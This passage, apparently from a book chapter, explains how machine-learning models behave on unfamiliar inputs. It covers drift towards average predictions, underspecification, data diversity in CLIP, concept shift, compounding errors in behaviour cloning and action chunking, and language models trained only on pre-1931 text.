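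### Falling back on the average

Networks with many inputs, such as the pixels of an image, often behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to drift towards a single value. That value was often close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best answer for a model that has to ignore its input. It is the *f* that minimises

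(1/*N*) Σ L(*f*, *yᵢ*),

where the sum runs over the *N* training labels *yᵢ* and L is the loss. For squared error, the solution is the average label, which is 2.5 in the threat example. For log loss, it gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training data, by the same calculation as for the 80:20 files.

The researchers trained networks on eight datasets. Five contained pictures of animals and objects, and the others contained pictures of skin lesions, faces labelled with ages, and Amazon reviews. Some of the test inputs had added noise or blur. Others were sketches of objects the networks had learned from photographs, images from patients in other countries, or reviews by different reviewers. The researchers measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a separate classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The easier the two were to tell apart, the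 closer the networks' predictions came to the optimal constant solution. This held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to signals weakening inside the network. After training, each layer's weights respond mainly to a narrow set of patterns. An unfamiliar input contains less of these patterns, so each layer passes on a weaker signal. If the signal fell to 60% of its normal strength at each of five layers, only about 8% would remain. The constants that the units add do not depend on the input, so they come to dominate the output. The researchers measured the signals and found that they shrank in the later layers, consistent with this explanation. They also calculated the network's output with no signal at a late layer, and it was close to the optimal constant solution.

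It is less clear why the constants should add up to that solution. In a simplified network, Kang and colleagues proved that the final constant depends only on the labels of the training cases nearest the boundary between the classes. This constant matches the optimal constant solution if those cases have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, but the theory does not guarantee that they do. The result for Amazon reviews may also overstate the effect, because the researchers made that shift larger by keeping only reviews that the network had classified wrongly, and networks are often less confident about such cases anyway.

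When a classifier trained on past decisions is given a case unlike those in its data, its predicted probabilities drift towards how often people made each decision. If a committee refused 80% of all applicants, a very unusual file will get a refusal probability near 0.8, and a model that picks the likelier option will refuse it. The judges in North Carolina jailed 23.3% of defendants, so a model of their decisions that behaved this way would release any sufficiently unusual defendant. Neither decision would depend much on the person concerned. The less extreme probability could serve as a warning, but a classifier trained only to choose between past decisions cannot decline to decide.

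The drift has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits on images they had altered to fool it, its predictions moved away from the optimal constant solution and the signals inside the network grew stronger. They also tested a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the constant solution, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it, towards higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

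These exceptions suggest one way to reconcile the drift with straight-line extrapolation. A blurred face contains less of what the network responds to, while a speckled face contains more, as does a threat score of 30. Rocha and colleagues instead attribute straight-line extrapolation to networks with few inputs and unlimited outputs, and the drift to networks with many inputs, outputs confined to probabilities, and normalisation layers that keep signals within bounds. Limits on the output cannot be the whole explanation, because the formula that gave odds of 72 billion to one also outputs a probability. Kang and colleagues also found similar trends in networks without normalisation layers, though the number of inputs may still matter.

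Rocha and colleagues consider the drift more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible middling answer arouses less suspicion than an absurd one. An official who sees a recommended response of 15 on a five-point scale will know something has gone wrong, but a recommendation of 2.5 looks reasonable.

Recent models can also fail without warning. TabPFN and TabICL are networks for data in tables, which many decision archives use. Their developers trained them on millions of synthetic datasets. A user supplies a table of past cases and some new ones, and the network labels the new cases without further training. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, point out that in each synthetic dataset, the labelled examples and the test questions came from the same process. The networks were therefore trained only on new cases that resemble the old ones, and their accuracy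 can fall unnoticed when real new cases differ from the old ones. Other researchers had retrained TabPFN on synthetic data that change over time. When Nguyen and colleagues tested that version on 14 datasets, every shift between old and new cases that they had classed as harmful remained harmful.

### Features that happened to predict the label

A case can be unfamiliar because it combines common features in a new way. Suppose every past crisis in an archive involved both a blockade and a border clash, or neither. A model that predicts retaliation adds one weight to its total for a blockade and another for a clash. Only the sum of the two weights affects the loss, so weights of 2 and 0 fit exactly as well as 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. If a new crisis involves a blockade but no clash, and the rest of the total is zero, the three models give retaliation a probability of 88%, 73% and 50%. A penalty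 on the squares of the weights would select the model with 1 and 1, although no case in the archive supports that split over the other two.

Xu and colleagues give the example of a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. The collection cannot show whether the label "camel" refers to the animal or the sand. A network that relies on the sand will do as well on held-out photos from the same collection as one that relies on the animal, but it will fail on a camel in a field.

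In other archives, the accidental feature makes the model more accurate, so training favours using it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous. Their judgment may have used information missing from the image, so the most accurate model for that archive has to use the ink. A clinic using the network to help with diagnosis would show it lesions that nobody had marked yet.

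Two models trained in the same way can fail differently, so such mismatches are not the only problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of a model on the same data, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The copies scored about equally well on held-out cases. The researchers then ran stress tests that included measuring accuracy separately for different groups, using data from altered conditions, and changing one aspect of an input at a time. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, copies with equal scores behaved differently under stress. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, because several different models are equally acceptable given the training data and the held-out test.

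A court that trained its bail model twice could therefore get two models with the same test score but different recommendations for an unusual defendant. The court could not use the score to choose between them. The stress tests can reveal the disagreement, but only for changes that somebody thought to test.

Choosing a model more carefully does not help if every candidate relies on the same accidental pattern in the data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies networks that predict a label partly by recognising where the data came from, and compares versions of a network saved at different points in training. Even the version that did best on the shifted test data, which a developer would not normally have, performed unsatisfactorily.

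Developers may also not know which accidental associations to look for. *SPELUNKA* (2026) reports that vision-language models, which relate images to text, are still prone to them, and that they are hard to find because nobody has a list in advance. Earlier methods mostly look for groups of cases on which a model does badly at a defined task. These methods are less useful when there is no clear measure of success, as is common with decisions.

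### Keeping the model and changing the data

A model's form affects what it does in situations its data do not contain, but the data determine which situations those are. Researchers have separated the two effects by training the same model on different collections of images. Many of these experiments use CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million captioned images. Earlier image classifiers learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. On a second collection made to resemble ImageNet, most of these classifiers lost 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP lost six.

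In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible reasons for CLIP's advantage in robustness, including its use of captions. They recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, then trained one model on the pictures with their text and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. The text did not make the model more robust. The researchers concluded that almost all of the advantage came from the greater diversity of CLIP's training images.

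Training on diverse images might help a model because it learns something general about objects, or because the images include more of what the test contains. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) compared these explanations in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, using renditions such as drawings and paintings. They trained one CLIP model on 57 million natural images, which are mostly photographs, and another on 57 million random images from the same web collection, an estimated 8% to 14% of which were renditions. The first model was almost as accurate as the second on natural images (36.9% against 37.6%) but much less accurate on renditions (22.0% against 40.7%). When they replaced 13 million of the first model's natural images with renditions, its score on renditions rose to 40.5%.

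Most of CLIP's apparent ability to go beyond photographs therefore came from training on drawings. Some of what the models learned from photographs did carry over to drawings, since 22% is far above chance, and models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The relative gap stayed about the same from 4 million training images to 57 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist in larger datasets but did not test any.

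Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, varied the mixture more finely. They set aside some object classes and tested whether the model could recognise sketches of them. In all but the last row of the table, the training data included those objects but no sketches of them. The four other styles were clip art, infographics, paintings and quick drawings.

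| Training images | Accuracy on sketches of the set-aside objects |
|---|---|
| Mostly photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, and sketches of other objects in the test's answer list | 19.2% |
| Photographs, and sketches of objects outside the answer list | 27.1% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, four other styles, and sketches of other objects in the answer list | 28.1% |
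| Photographs, four other styles, and sketches of objects outside the answer list | 36.9% |
| Photographs, four other styles, and sketches that include the set-aside objects | 44.3% |

Variety helped a lot, even without any sketches. But training on sketches of some objects in the answer list slightly lowered the model's accuracy on sketches of the others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to label any sketch as one of the objects it had already seen sketched. Accuracy rose by eight or nine points when they trained it on sketches of objects not on the list, which supports this explanation.

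If a government's archive of past decisions contains only two cyberattacks, and the government answered both with sanctions, a model trained on the archive may learn to predict sanctions for any cyberattack. A model trained with no examples of cyberattacks might instead rely on more general features, such as the damage done.

Later work also finds that the training data matter most. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) reports large gains, including on out-of-distribution tests, from selecting better training data while keeping the architecture, training recipe and computing power the same. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used over 6,000 saved language models and found that training data affected how progress in training carried over to other tasks far more than size or architecture did.

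A model can lose some of what it gained from broad training when it is fine-tuned. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that, on the datasets least like the training data, every method of fine-tuning the whole CLIP model gave worse results than leaving it unchanged. An organisation that fine-tunes a broad model on its own past decisions may face the same problem, although these experiments tested naming objects in pictures, a task that usually has an agreed right answer.

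### Familiar cases with new answers

A sketch of a dog has the same correct label as a photograph of one, so the CLIP experiments mainly concern covariate shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that concept shift is common in tables of records, because the tables leave out variables that affect the answer. Records of admissions and bail decisions also leave out such variables.

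Suppose the committee in the 80:20 example accepted its 20 applicants because of letters that the data do not record, and 50 of the next year's 100 similar applicants have such letters. The committee applies the same standard and refuses only 50. The model still predicts a 0.8 probability of refusal because the recorded features are the same, but the correct probability is now 0.5.

Standards and habits change too. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness as examples. *Exploratory Visual Analysis for Increasing Data Readiness in Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) describes a disease that doctors diagnose differently because of new knowledge. *Explanation Shift* (2023) uses people's buying behaviour before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic.

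When the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes after training, a model can make confident but wrong predictions even for inputs that appear thousands of times in its training data. Suppose doctors used to give a certain diagnosis to 95% of patients with a particular set of symptoms, and new criteria reduce this to 5%. Because the symptoms are common in the training data, the model's prediction does not move towards an average, and it still gives the diagnosis a 95% probability. Its average log loss on these patients rises from 0.20 to 2.85, while a model that predicted 50% for every patient would have a loss of 0.69. Training on more records from before the change would only make the estimate of the old rate more precise.

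Even a small change in demand can be expensive. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) uses the example of a shop that orders stock before it knows the demand. If each missed sale costs *b* and each unsold item costs *h*, the best order is the quantity that demand stays below with probability *b*/(*b* + *h*). Suppose a missed sale costs $4 and an unsold item $1, and past demand was equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150. The best order is then 130. If demand rises by 40 across the whole range, the best order becomes 170, but a model fitted to past demand still orders 130. The shop then runs out 60% of the time instead of 20%, and its average cost is $80 instead of $40.

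Monitoring the inputs does not reveal pure concept shift, in which the right answers change but the distribution of features stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues built an alarm for TabPFN and TabICL to detect harmful shifts without needing the right answers for new cases. When the distribution of features has not changed, the alarm sounds with probability at most α + 1/(*K* + 1), where α is a rate that the user chooses and *K* is the number of batches of familiar cases used to calibrate the alarm. With α = 0.05 and *K* = 99, the alarm would therefore sound for at most 6% of batches under pure concept shift, however wrong the predictions had become.

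Retraining on new decisions corrects the model slowly if old and new records count equally. Suppose a hospital sees the same number of patients with certain symptoms each year. For nine years, 95% of them received one diagnosis, but after the diagnostic criteria changed, only 5% did. After one year under the new criteria, the best single estimate of the probability of the old diagnosis in the combined records is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. A model that picks the more likely answer would keep giving the old diagnosis until the hospital had nine years of new records.

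## Successive decisions: how small errors lead to unfamiliar situations

If an admissions model misjudges one applicant, the next applicant's file stays the same, but a driving model's mistakes affect its next decision because its steering determines where the car will be a moment later. The same applies to a doctor who adjusts a patient's dose every day, or a government that responds to each of its adversary's replies.

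For tasks like these, developers train a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. Behaviour cloning trains the policy by supervised learning on recordings of an expert. Each recorded moment is one training example, with the situation as the features and the expert's action as the label. Once trained, the policy chooses every action in an episode itself. The number of successive decisions in an episode is called the horizon.

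The record contains only situations that the expert got into. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes policies trained to play Super Mario Bros., a video game in which Mario has to jump over obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the record never showed Mario standing right up against one. A policy trained on this record sometimes failed to jump in time and then left Mario stuck against the obstacle. Recording more of the expert's games did not help, because the expert never got stuck.

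This is a covariate shift that the policy itself causes by getting into situations that were rare or absent in its training data. Unlike the feedback loop in predictive policing, this shift does not depend on retraining and can happen within a single episode.

### How mistakes add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage such mistakes can do. Suppose an episode has *T* steps, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert on an average fraction ε of the steps in situations the expert visited. Until its first mistake, the policy meets the same situations and incurs the same costs as the expert. The chance that it has made a mistake by any given step is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is at most *T*ε. After a mistake, the extra cost is at most 1 per step. Over *T* steps, the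 expected extra cost is therefore at most *T* × *T*ε = *T*²ε.

With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, this quadratic bound is 100, which is the worst total possible, so the bound guarantees nothing. A bound of *T*ε, which grows in proportion to the horizon, would be 1.

The policy reaches a cost of 100 if it always makes a mistake at the first step, never recovers, and would make no other mistakes in the expert's situations. Its average error rate in those situations is still one in 100. If the mistakes are spread evenly, the cost depends on whether the policy can recover. The table gives the expected extra cost when the chance of a mistake is 1% at every step.

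| Steps in the episode | Policy never recovers from its first mistake | Policy recovers at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 10 |

Without recovery, an episode that is ten times as long, with 100 steps instead of 10, costs about 70 times as much.

A policy can also go wrong because it relies on its own earlier answers. Suppose a model logs whether a door is open, using its previous entry and a sensor that detects when someone opens or closes the door. During training the previous entry is always correct, and the model gets 1% of entries wrong. In use, one mistake makes every later entry wrong until a second mistake reverses it. A formula by Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues cite, gives an average of about 29 wrong entries in 100 for this kind of problem.

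### Asking the expert about the policy's own situations

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It collects the expert's answers for the situations that the policy gets into:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the record.
2. The policy performs the task, and the developer records the situations it gets into, including those that follow its mistakes.
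3. The expert gives the right action for each of these situations.
4. The developer adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4, then keeps whichever policy does best in a final test.

The researchers tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person provided the correct steering. Ordinary behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of training data, because the person's laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training, and never fell off after 15.

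Each round required about 1,000 steering labels. The software steered five times a second, so if the person worked at the speed of the game, 15 rounds took about 50 minutes. For Mario, the researchers used 20 rounds of 5,000 labels, which would have taken a person more than five and a half hours at the same speed. They avoided this labeling work by using the planning program as the expert.

Besides taking up the expert's time, this method requires letting a half-trained policy act, which is harmless in a game but would be unacceptable with a hospital's patients. The expert also has to say how they would steer a kart they are not driving, and their answer may differ from what they would do at the wheel.

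DAgger's guarantee depends on whether mistakes are reversible. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most about *uT*ε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the policy visits. The factor *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can usually recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the bound grows in proportion to the horizon *T*. If one wrong action can ruin the whole episode, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is quadratic again.

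### When the horizon matters less

For over a decade, the quadratic bound was a standard argument for methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that ordinary behaviour cloning can do much better than the bound suggests if the developer trains with log loss. They analysed the share of episodes in which the policy makes any mistake. An episode without a mistake earns no less reward than the expert's, and an episode with one earns at most *R* less, where *R* is the largest possible total reward. The average shortfall is therefore at most *R* times the share of episodes that contain a mistake.

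The quadratic bound is instead based on the share of decisions that are wrong. If a policy gets 1% of decisions wrong and its mistakes are independent, 63% of 100-step episodes contain at least one mistake. If the same number of mistakes all occur in 1% of episodes, the average extra cost is at most 1. The two results are compatible because the quadratic bound allows for the worst way of distributing the mistakes.

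Foster and colleagues prove that, with log loss, the extra cost is at most

8*R* · ln(2*M*/δ) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of recorded episodes, *M* is the number of different policies the model could represent, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 10,000 episodes, a million possible policies and a δ of 5%, this is 1.4% of *R*. If each step can cost up to 1, then *R* equals the horizon, and the bound is 1.4 for 100 steps and 14 for 1,000. It grows linearly.

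The result depends on three assumptions:

- The expert is deterministic, always taking the same action in the same situation.
- The expert uses the same rule at every step, or at least the rules for different steps share most of their parameters. If each step had an unrelated rule, *n* episodes would provide only *n* examples of each, and the growth could be quadratic again.
- The model is able to represent the expert's rule exactly. An expert who uses unrecorded information can violate this assumption, and the resulting errors can still multiply over the horizon.

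Randomised experts are harder to copy. Halving the bound on the extra cost takes twice as many episodes for a deterministic expert, but can take four times as many for a randomised one. In the worst case, the number of episodes needed to keep the total extra cost below a fixed amount grows with the square of the horizon, but it grows only linearly if no single action changes the expected total cost by more than a fixed amount. Judges and committees who decide the same kind of file differently on different days would count as randomised experts.

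Foster and colleagues also prove that no method that consults the expert during training, including DAgger, can improve on their guarantee in every problem that meets the three assumptions. They still expect such methods to help in practice, where the assumptions often fail. In their experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the extra cost did not increase with the horizon. However, the imitator in each had the same neural network architecture as the expert, which ensured that the third assumption held, and this match is impossible when the expert is human. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, the extra cost did increase, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex rule.

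### Actions on a continuous scale

Counting mistake-free episodes makes sense when an action is a choice between a few buttons, but not for steering, because a policy will almost never choose exactly the same angle as a person. Every steering episode then contains mistakes, so we need to ask whether small mistakes grow.

Suppose a kart's distance from the centre line shrinks by 10% at every step if nobody steers. If the policy adds an error of 1 mm at each step, the distance never exceeds 10 mm. Now suppose the expert always drove exactly along the centre line without steering, so the record contains only decisions made at a distance of zero. A policy that never steers fits this record, but so does one that, at a distance of *x*, steers a further 0.2*x* away from the line. The second policy multiplies the distance by 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 at each step. A single error of 1 mm then grows to almost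 14 metres after 100 steps, although the kart would have returned to the line without any steering.

A developer could avoid the problem here by choosing the policy that never steers. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes problems that have no such solution. The demonstrations fit two possible worlds, which differ in how actions affect the next situation and in how the expert responds. Each expert's rule is stable in its own world but unstable in the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both but would copy the expert poorly. A policy that copies the expert well therefore amplifies small errors in at least one of the worlds, and the data are too limited to show which world is real.

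They prove that the error in use can be exponentially larger than the error on the expert's data, even if the effects of any disturbance would fade quickly. This holds for every method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a simple policy. A policy is simple if small changes in the situation cause small changes in the action and its randomness, if any, is the same in every situation. Policies that use the past, change abruptly or vary their randomness can avoid this. But if the system is unstable by itself, as a balancing robot is, there are problems that no method can solve by learning only from the expert's ordinary demonstrations. These are worst cases that the researchers designed, so they do not show how often real tasks behave this way.

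Simple behaviour cloning can also succeed if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) propose adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording. In the kart example, the noise would push the kart off the centre line, and the record would show how the expert brought it back. They prove that this stops errors from growing exponentially, even in systems that are unstable without the expert's control, and that it does so without DAgger's repeated rounds. On a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as more advanced methods that repeatedly collect new data. The method would be harder to justify in medicine, where it would mean randomly changing the doses a doctor gives.

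### Carrying out several actions before looking again

Behaviour cloning works well enough to have become a standard way to train robots, even though their movements are continuous. Part of the reason is action chunking, in which a policy predicts a sequence of actions and the robot carries out several of them before the policy receives a new observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, say that nearly every large effort to train robot policies since 2023 has used it. On 90 simulated tasks from the Libero benchmark, their policies succeeded 68.9% of the time when they chose one action at a time and 89.2% with chunking. This is surprising because a robot that gets new observations less often should be slower to correct its mistakes.

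Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to stability. During a chunk, the policy does not react to the robot's deviations, so it cannot amplify them. In the kart example, a deviation would shrink to 43% of its size over eight steps without steering. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the system is stable on its own, long enough chunks prevent deviations from growing exponentially, even when the expert bases decisions only on the current situation.

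Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that chunks mainly make up for the policy's lack of memory. Most robot policies receive only the last one or two camera images, while a human demonstrator remembers what they have been doing. The researchers trained policies on four simulated tasks to copy either people or computer experts, which used only information the policy also received. Policies that copied people did best when they carried out several actions at a time, while those that copied the computer experts did best when they chose a new action at every step. Adding pauses, hidden plans and repeated alignment movements to one computer expert made longer chunks helpful again. This evidence is strong because only the demonstrations changed, while the policy and the training method stayed the same.

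Compounding errors still mattered when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations from a computer expert without memory, the best policy carried out actions in chunks of four. With 200 or more, longer chunks no longer had an advantage. Zeng and colleagues suggest that scarce data may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found that chunks helped with this kind of expert on a tool-hanging task.

Lazzati and colleagues tested these explanations with a delayed policy, which chooses each action from an observation several steps old. This policy makes a new decision at every step, so it neither commits to a sequence of actions nor reduces the number of decisions. The table shows success rates on the Libero tasks and on a tool-hanging task from another benchmark.

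| How the policy acts | 90 Libero tasks | Tool hanging |
|---|---|---|
| One action from the current observation | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Chunks of actions | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| One action from an old observation, fixed delay | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| One action from an old observation, random delay | 93.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero, the delayed policy did better than chunks, so committing to a sequence of actions cannot be what made chunks work there. Lazzati and colleagues give two reasons why old observations help. People's actions often depend on what happened earlier, and an older observation contains less of the error the policy has since built up. On tool hanging, a fixed delay recovered only half of the benefit of chunks, but a random delay recovered most of it. They conclude that a chunked policy also works like a group of predictors, each using an observation of a different age, and that combining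 them reduces error much as averaging several judges' scores does.

Both 2026 papers find that human demonstrators rely on the past, but they disagree about how much this explains why chunks help. Lazzati and colleagues found little relationship between how strongly a task's demonstrations depended on the past and how much chunks helped. Some of the disagreement may come from the amount of data, since Lazzati and colleagues had 50 demonstrations per task and Zeng and colleagues mostly used at least 200. The speed of control also matters, since delayed policies no longer performed as well as chunks when the robot acted 50 to 60 times a second instead of 15 to 20.

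### Repeating the last action

In one of the Libero tasks, the demonstrators moved the robot's hand to a drawer handle and paused before pulling. The image hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that receives only the current image must give pulling the same probability at every step. If people wait for ten steps and then pull, 10 of the 11 examples with that image have the label "wait". A policy trained on these examples will wait forever if it always picks the more likely action. If it instead samples actions according to their probabilities, it will wait for ten steps on average, but it will pull immediately in one attempt out of 11.

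Zeng and colleagues saw robots fail in a similar way. In a furniture assembly task, a robot hovered over a table leg and kept repeating the approach without picking the leg up. Each movement reasonably copied something in the demonstrations, but two images could not show how many times the robot had already made it.

Giving the policy a longer history, including its own recent actions, is the obvious remedy, but it can cause a more literal kind of repetition, in which the policy copies its last action. Suppose a driver starts to brake in 2% of the recorded moments when they aren't already braking. A policy that always repeats the last action will agree with the driver in 98% of such moments in held-out data, but on the road it will never start braking.

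A policy that also uses the camera image can still go wrong. Suppose the image shows a hazard that is ten times more common when drivers start to brake than when they carry on. This raises the odds of braking from 1:49 to 10:49, a probability of 17%. That prediction is correct for a human driver, who would probably have braked already if the hazard had seemed serious. But when the policy is driving, the last action was its own, and its failure to brake a moment ago is no evidence that the road is safe. That failure still lowers the probability of braking at every step.

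De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called this problem causal confusion in 2019, because the policy treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as a reason for it. Leaving past actions out of the features may not prevent it. In their example, the camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, so a policy can learn to brake when the light is on.

Codevilla and colleagues described a related failure in simulated driving the same year. Their cars sometimes stopped and did not start again. In the training data, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later. For example, if a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and the software records ten decisions a second, a policy that never restarts matches the driver on 299 of the 300 decisions. In 2020, Wen and colleagues called such policies "copycats" and tried to train networks to discard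 information about the previous action.

Zeng and colleagues attribute most robot policies still receiving only one or two images to causal confusion, but their results suggest that longer histories have become safer with more data and better networks. They tested this on two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a bag barely larger than it.

| Images the policy received | Pill, 2 actions at a time | Pill, 8 actions at a time | Paper, 2 actions at a time | Paper, 8 actions at a time |
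|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 60% | 85% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

Robots given two images did better when they carried out eight actions before looking again, while those given eight images did better when they looked again after two actions. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the true success rate behind the 90% could plausibly be as low as 70%, but the simulated tasks showed the same pattern. In the best setting, success fell again with 12 images, probably because a longer history takes more data to learn from. That would also fit the results of Lazzati and colleagues, who had less data and found that policies given the full history usually performed very poorly.

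Zeng and colleagues found that a variant of DAgger did not stop the repetition. In each of three rounds, a person marked the point where a failed attempt started to go wrong, and an expert demonstrated the rest of the task from there. Each round added 40 corrections, and the marking took so much work that the researchers tested only five chunk lengths. The corrections reduced basic errors such as missed insertions, but policies that had copied the expert who paused and repeated alignments still got stuck in loops. The corrections contained the same pauses and alignments, and two images still did not show how long the robot had been trying.

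## Language models trained on records of the past

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. In its first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, it learns by behaviour cloning on written text. Every position in a document is a training example. The features are the tokens so far, the label is the token that comes next, and the penalty is log loss. A single page supplies several hundred labels, and nobody has to add them by hand.

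Suppose the words "the quickest way to reach New York from London is by" appear 100 times in a collection of old newspapers, followed by "steamer" 95 times and "airship" five times. Log loss is lowest if the model gives "steamer" a probability of 95%, just as it was lowest at 80% for the committee's 100 identical files. That prediction matches the newspapers and was good advice in 1925, but a model trained on them will still make the same prediction today.

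Pretraining alone produces a base model. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained on Polish text from before 1918, points out that a base model only continues text. It might continue a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, usually by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and then rewarding the answers that a judge prefers.

This later training can change habits that the model learned from its original text. For example, people who hear that some students passed usually conclude that not all did, although logically "some" allows for all. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) measured how often OLMo-3, an open language model, read "some" as "not all". The base model did so 75.6% of the time, compared with 39.7% for a version fine-tuned on written-out reasoning and 78.2% for a version trained from the same base model by reward on mathematics.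 Which habits survive evidently depends on the kind of later training, so a finding about a base model may not hold for the chatbot built from it.

### A model whose records stop in 1930

Modern language models are trained on text about almost everything a researcher might test them on, so it is hard to tell whether an answer came from that text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, avoided this by training a model called talkie on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text came from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Talkie has 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on text from the web.

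The twin did better on standard tests. About half of the gap disappeared when the researchers left out questions that would have made no sense in 1930, and the two models were similar on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The rest of the gap may have little to do with dates, because the software that transcribed the old text from scanned pages made many mistakes. In a separate experiment, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on transcriptions made by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Comparing the twin with the older-text model therefore shows the effect of changing the whole collection of text, including its quality and mix of subjects.

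Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, came closer to isolating the effect of period. They trained their own model, TypewriterLM, on text from 1700 to 1913 and compared it with talkie and other models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They kept only scenes, such as cooking and fishing, that did not depend on modern knowledge. Then they had a modern language model rewrite many of these in old-fashioned prose, so that someone baking cookies might become someone baking biscuits at the hearth.

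| Model | Training text | Correct, modern wording | Correct, old-fashioned wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | Up to 2019 | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 36.2% | 40.0% |

On the rewritten questions, the two modern models scored lower and TypewriterLM scored higher, while talkie's change was within the margin of error. The rewriting may have made some questions harder or easier, but that would not explain why the scores moved in opposite directions. A modern model also depends on the language of its period, though this is easy to miss when the tests come from the same period.

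A model trained only on text from one period can still be insensitive to differences within that period. *Chronologic* (2026) found talkie only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade. Its imitations of 19th-century prose tended to sound too modern, probably because publishers produced more books towards the end of the period, so the later decades supplied more of the training text.

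### How later events look to talkie

A model's surprise at a piece of text is its log loss on that text, usually measured in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one character. If one of two 100-character descriptions scores 0.2 bits per byte higher than the other, the model assigns it a probability about a million (2²⁰) times lower.

Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times. Surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. On its own, this rise could mean that later events are harder for any model to predict, perhaps because their descriptions contain more unusual names. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a model trained on classical Chinese, traces the standard way of testing this to Lazaridou and colleagues, who compared such a rise with the results of a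 control model. Luo and colleagues made this comparison using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Surprise rose around the cutoff dates of the models trained on old text, but stayed flat for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model. This is good evidence that the rise comes from the lack of later records in the training data.

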